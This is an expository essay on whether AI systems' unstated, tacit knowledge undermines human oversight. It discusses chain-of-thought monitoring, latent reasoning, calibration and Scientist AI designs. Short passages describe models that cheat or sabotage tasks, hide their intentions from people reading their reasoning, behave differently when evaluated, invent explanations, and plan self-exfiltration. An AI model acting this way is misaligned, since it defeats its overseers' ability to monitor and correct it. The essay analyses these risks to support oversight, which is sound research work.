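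Suppose a machine stores the thought that a nurse warned a patient about a drug. A person inspecting it could follow the links between the nurse, the patient, the drug and the act of warning to find out who warned whom. A list of words from the Jacobian lens would not show this. But the vector for "warned" might also record how urgent the warning was, how sure the nurse sounded and many things that have no name.

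To read the entry, the person would need a dictionary that gives the nearest English word for each vector. The dictionary would turn the entry back into "the nurse warned the patient about the drug" and lose everything the vectors expressed beyond those words. Two entries with the same translation could lead the machine to act differently. A tool that wrote a paragraph about each vector would recover more, but it could make the same kinds of errors as the autoencoders.

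Drexler's *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* presents QNRs as a large shared store of knowledge for AI systems to consult, not as a replacement for the rest of the network. The networks that act skilfully and converse fluently would remain, and they might be opaque. Even with a perfect dictionary, people could read only the store, just as they can read only the files of the Smallville agents.

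## Does the unsaid part matter for oversight?

An overseer doesn't need to know everything an AI system knows. A hatchery manager can run the business without learning how a sexer tells the chicks apart, as long as the chicks are sorted correctly. Some researchers expect the things an overseer most needs to know, such as a system's aims and plans, to appear in words, and they are content to leave perception tacit. Others worry that a plan in plain English can rest on a judgment nobody can read, so the unsaid knowledge may be what the overseer needs.

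### Why long plans pass through words

Fabien Roger's *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023) combines three guesses. The first is that the earliest AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which are about as capable as people at most intellectual work) will have language models at their core. The second is that a model cannot find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass, or one run through its layers. The third is that models will solve complex tasks by writing English to themselves. If all three are right, a dangerous plan should appear in text that people can read. Roger put the probability of all three at about 20 per cent, assuming that AGI arrives before 2030. One of his doubts was that heavy training by trial and error might lead models to develop a private language more powerful than English.

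Many leading models now write themselves a text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that they must do this for hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, a design in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it, so the chain of thought serves as the model's working memory.

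Suppose a model has 60 layers, and each can complete one step of a calculation. A plan with 600 steps, each depending on the one before, needs at least ten runs through the layers, so it must pass through written text at least nine times, which could take as few as nine tokens. The argument guarantees that some of the reasoning appears in the text, but the incriminating part may not. It also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect that they can because models learn from human writing and so tend to use words as people do. Anthropic found that suppressing the J-space ruined a model's performance on two-step puzzles but left its writing fluent, which also suggests that reasoning in steps depends on states a model can put into words.

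Models that cheat or sabotage a task often write things like "Let's hack" first. Korbak and colleagues accept that nobody knows how often models do this because they have to, and how often they only tend to. The difference matters because a tendency can disappear. For example, a model might stop writing out its intentions if training penalised long chains of thought, or if it learned that people were reading them.

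*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests of what dangerous things models can do without a chain of thought. Researchers could make a model answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. If it can't then work out how to copy itself to an outside computer, a successful plan to do it would probably leave a written trace. If it can work this out, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe.

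Some harms need little planning. An AI system that already manages a hospital's drug orders could kill a patient by changing one number. Korbak and colleagues think the worst harms probably require difficult reasoning, but they leave the question open and expect more exceptions as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

### Will models keep thinking in words?

Developers have reasons to let models reason without text. According to *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, a developer might think that words like "the" and "is" waste computation and that some useful thoughts may not fit into language. A model could instead pass its activations from one step to the next without turning them into words.

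A looped Transformer can do more computation before it writes a token because it runs the same layers several times. If the 60-layer model ran its layers ten times, it could complete all 600 steps without writing anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's reported use of this design in GPT-6 Astra alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

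The argument from necessity is therefore strongest for ordinary Transformers on tasks that need long chains of reasoning. Developers can weaken it by changing the model's design.

### A plain plan with an unreadable step

A plan can honestly list every step and still leave out what the overseer most needs to know. Suppose an AI system is choosing a design for a pressure tank. It writes that it has compared three designs, that the second "looks safe", and that it will order the second. Its aim is harmless and every step is in English, but whether the tank bursts depends on the judgment behind "looks safe". The network may have learned something real about welds, or only that neat drawings usually get approved, and it would write the same words in either case.

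*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate measures for legibility, which is whether people can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer. The plan for the tank is perfectly legible but has poor coverage.

Leaving perception tacit and stating only the conclusions works well when people can easily check the conclusions. If a chick sexer puts a chick in the wrong box, the mistake shows within weeks, when the chick grows a comb. But when a model reports "this tank is safe", the conclusion the overseer wants to check is itself the product of a tacit judgment. Asking the model for reasons may not help, because it might invent them, as Claude did when it explained how it added numbers. Requiring the model to use stated criteria could also make its judgment worse, if they replace better criteria that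 it cannot state.

### "The detector rates this scan 0.9"

Overseers can still learn a good deal about a judgment they cannot read. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant stores its beliefs as text. A separate neural network, the detector, rates scans of moles from 0 to 1 for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For one patient, the store contains the sentence "the detector rates this scan 0.9", followed by "refer the patient for a biopsy".

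A doctor who reads this learns why the assistant recommends a biopsy, and she can confirm the number in the detector's log. But the sentence describes the detector's output, so it can be true even if the patient is healthy. It doesn't tell her what in the scan produced the rating, whether the detector was trained on many similar scans, or whether 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of cancer.

A record of earlier cases can tell her what the number means. A detector is calibrated if about 90 per cent of the scans it rates 0.9 turn out to show melanoma, and the same holds for its other ratings. Suppose the hospital has biopsy results for 400 earlier scans with a rating of about 0.9. These figures are invented:

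| Scans rated about 0.9 | Number | Melanoma confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 248 | 62% |
| No ink beside the mole | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Ink beside the mole | 100 | 8 | 8% |

The first row shows that the detector is overconfident. The doctor can correct for this by reading 0.9 as 62 per cent, without knowing how the detector works. But the other rows show that this correction would be badly wrong for some patients. Surgeons sometimes draw on the skin beside a mole. In a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described research in which these markings easily misled a commercially approved melanoma detector.

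Someone has to suspect the ink before they can split the record this way. They could then test the suspicion by scanning 100 moles known to be harmless, drawing beside each one in ink, and scanning them again. If the ratings jump, the ink is responsible, even though the detector cannot report that.

The doctor also can't apply the record to a different group of patients. Suppose the 248 confirmed melanomas were among 310 in the hospital's files, and the other 152 scans came from 1,900 harmless moles. The detector then gives a rating of about 0.9 to 80 per cent of melanomas and 8 per cent of harmless moles. If a clinic uses the same detector to screen 10,000 people, each with one mole, and 200 of them have melanoma, about 160 of those 200 will get this rating, and so will about 784 of the others. Only about 17 per cent of the people with a rating of 0.9 would have melanoma.

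The assistant could store all this in ordinary English, for example: "The detector rates this scan 0.9. There is no ink. Of 300 similar scans at this hospital, 240 showed melanoma." For a routine case, this gives the doctor much of what she would want from a reason. She can treat the detector as a tested instrument, much as a customs officer treats a sniffer dog. But a reason could also help her anticipate problems in cases not in the record. If she had known that the detector responded to dark lines near a mole, she could have predicted the trouble with ink.

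Testing works better for a narrow detector, such as one that only rates moles, than for a general model that declares a plan safe. Korbak and colleagues point out that models sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated and may behave differently as a result. The mole detector is unlikely to do this, but a general model might do well in tests and badly afterwards.

### When does an intuition deserve trust?

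Psychologists have faced the same problem with human experts. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied people who use it well, such as fire commanders. They had expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. First, there must be valid cues, meaning stable links between what people can observe and what happens next. Second, the expert must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

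An expert can use cues without being able to name them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that newborns were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it, but at first could not explain how. Interviewers went through specific incidents with the nurses and identified the cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. The interviewers then used these cues to train other nurses. By contrast, people who predict the price of a single stock have no valid public cues to learn, because the price would already reflect them.

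In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that people can specify. Confidence is a poor sign that these conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel confident because their evidence is consistent, even when it is flimsy. They recommend looking instead at the environment and at how the person learned. This advice is useful for AI because overseers may be able to find out which examples a network learned from and who labelled them, even if they cannot read its weights.

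A melanoma detector trained on biopsied moles can meet both conditions. So can a network that judges tank designs, if it is trained on data about which tanks burst under pressure. If it is trained only on which designs engineers approved, it will learn to predict approval, including any mistakes the engineers habitually make.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands, and so gave them the disease. A hospital that biopsies only the moles its detector rates highly has a milder version of this problem. The melanomas that the detector misses never enter its record, so it looks more accurate than it is.

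Algorithms can use weaker cues than people can. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in which mechanical predictions beat clinicians in about half and lost in only eight. Much of the advantage comes from consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer for the same information. But an algorithm also needs a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of success and conditions that are unlikely to change. Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising the algorithm, although they note that people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

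### Rare and new situations

These conditions fail when there are no similar cases to learn from. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. In a more ordinary case, weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Experts are often skilled at only some parts of their job, and neither they nor observers can easily tell which parts those are.

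Even a perfect record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a system has declared 300 tank designs safe, and none of the tanks has failed. If the cases are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 designs without a failure. Nobody could collect that many cases for a decision such as whether to let a new kind of AI system run a power grid.

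There is therefore most reason to worry about unsaid knowledge when a decision is new and high-stakes. A doctor with hundreds of similar cases can do without the detector's reasons, but an overseer who reads that a new AI system "looks safe" has no such cases and needs to know the basis for that judgment.

Good experts sometimes recognise that a case is unusual. Kahneman and Klein describe doctors who notice that a patient fits no familiar category and start deliberately searching for a diagnosis. Overseers could build a similar check into an AI system by having it refuse cases unlike those it learned from. Without such a check, a detector that has never seen a tattoo might still give it a score of 0.9.

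### Keeping explicit knowledge explicit

Some knowledge is missing from the text only because developers chose to have a network learn it from examples. Kambhampati accepts that it was fruitless to insist on written rules for recognising faces, since people cannot state how they do it. But he objects that developers also ignore explicit knowledge when they have it. In one project, researchers had a system learn to solve the Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although its rules are simple. Companies also turn their written procedures into training data for a network to relearn. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the procedures and insists on working them out by watching colleagues.

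This is inefficient, and it also makes the system harder to oversee. If a bank has a written rule against lending above a certain amount, a customer or regulator can read it and object. But if a network has learned the rule from old decisions, they have to infer it from the network's behaviour, and the network might have learned a slightly different rule. Kambhampati traces many problems with interpretability, bias and reliability to this reliance on tacit learning.

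Part of Kambhampati's argument is out of date, because language models now accept written instructions readily and developers no longer have to turn every procedure into examples. But the network still has to interpret those instructions, as Ryle's regress suggests. Developers can avoid some of this interpretation by enforcing simple rules outside the network. In the melanoma example, a separate program could check each scan for ink and withhold the rating if it finds any. Kambhampati acknowledges that nobody yet has a fully principled way to combine explicit knowledge with learning.

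### Stated theories and unstated inference

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. The design deliberately separates two parts. The world model would produce theories about causes, written as statements in ordinary or formal language. The inference machine, a neural network, would take a question and a possible answer and estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

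Bengio and colleagues illustrate the division with the game of Go. Its rules fit on a page of code, but playing well requires a large network such as AlphaGo. Similarly, the equations of physics are short, but nobody can use them to calculate the exact properties of a large collection of molecules. Bengio and colleagues would keep the short part in writing and train a network to approximate the long calculations, using examples generated from the theories.

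The world model would favour short theories that fit the data. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. This preference serves the purpose that human judgments of plausibility serve in Christiano's scheme. Bengio and colleagues expect the resulting theories to be readable, as human scientific theories are. This is plausible for familiar subjects, but a short theory could use concepts its readers lack.

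When several theories fit the evidence, the inference machine should take all of them into account. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and one gives a proposed action a 20 per cent chance of causing serious harm while the other gives it none. The average is 10 per cent, so a safety check with a limit of 1 per cent would block the action. If the system had relied only on the second theory, the check would have allowed it.

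An overseer could read both theories and see why they disagree, but she could not read how the network arrived at its estimate. Bengio and colleagues compare a network's immediate output to human intuition, which can be incoherent or biased. They would give the system extra time to write explanations and arguments that improve its estimates. They also expect the estimates to approach the correct probabilities, given the theories, as developers use more computing power to train the network.

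Stating the theories makes the unstated part easier to test, because researchers can work out some simple cases exactly, such as the properties of a small molecule, and compare the results with the network's answers. They can't do this with "this tank looks safe" if no one has stated what makes a tank safe. But a network that is accurate on small molecules may still be wrong about large ones, which are the ones researchers need it for.

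The proposal is also at an early stage. When Bengio and colleagues published it, researchers had tried these methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for fairly small networks to produce.

To allow for the network's errors, Bengio and colleagues would put a range around each estimate and make the safety check more cautious when the range is wide. If the network estimates a 0.5 per cent chance of harm, but the range runs from 0.1 to 3 per cent, a check with a limit of 1 per cent should block the action. Common methods for calculating such ranges assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set them, so the ranges may be too narrow in unfamiliar situations.
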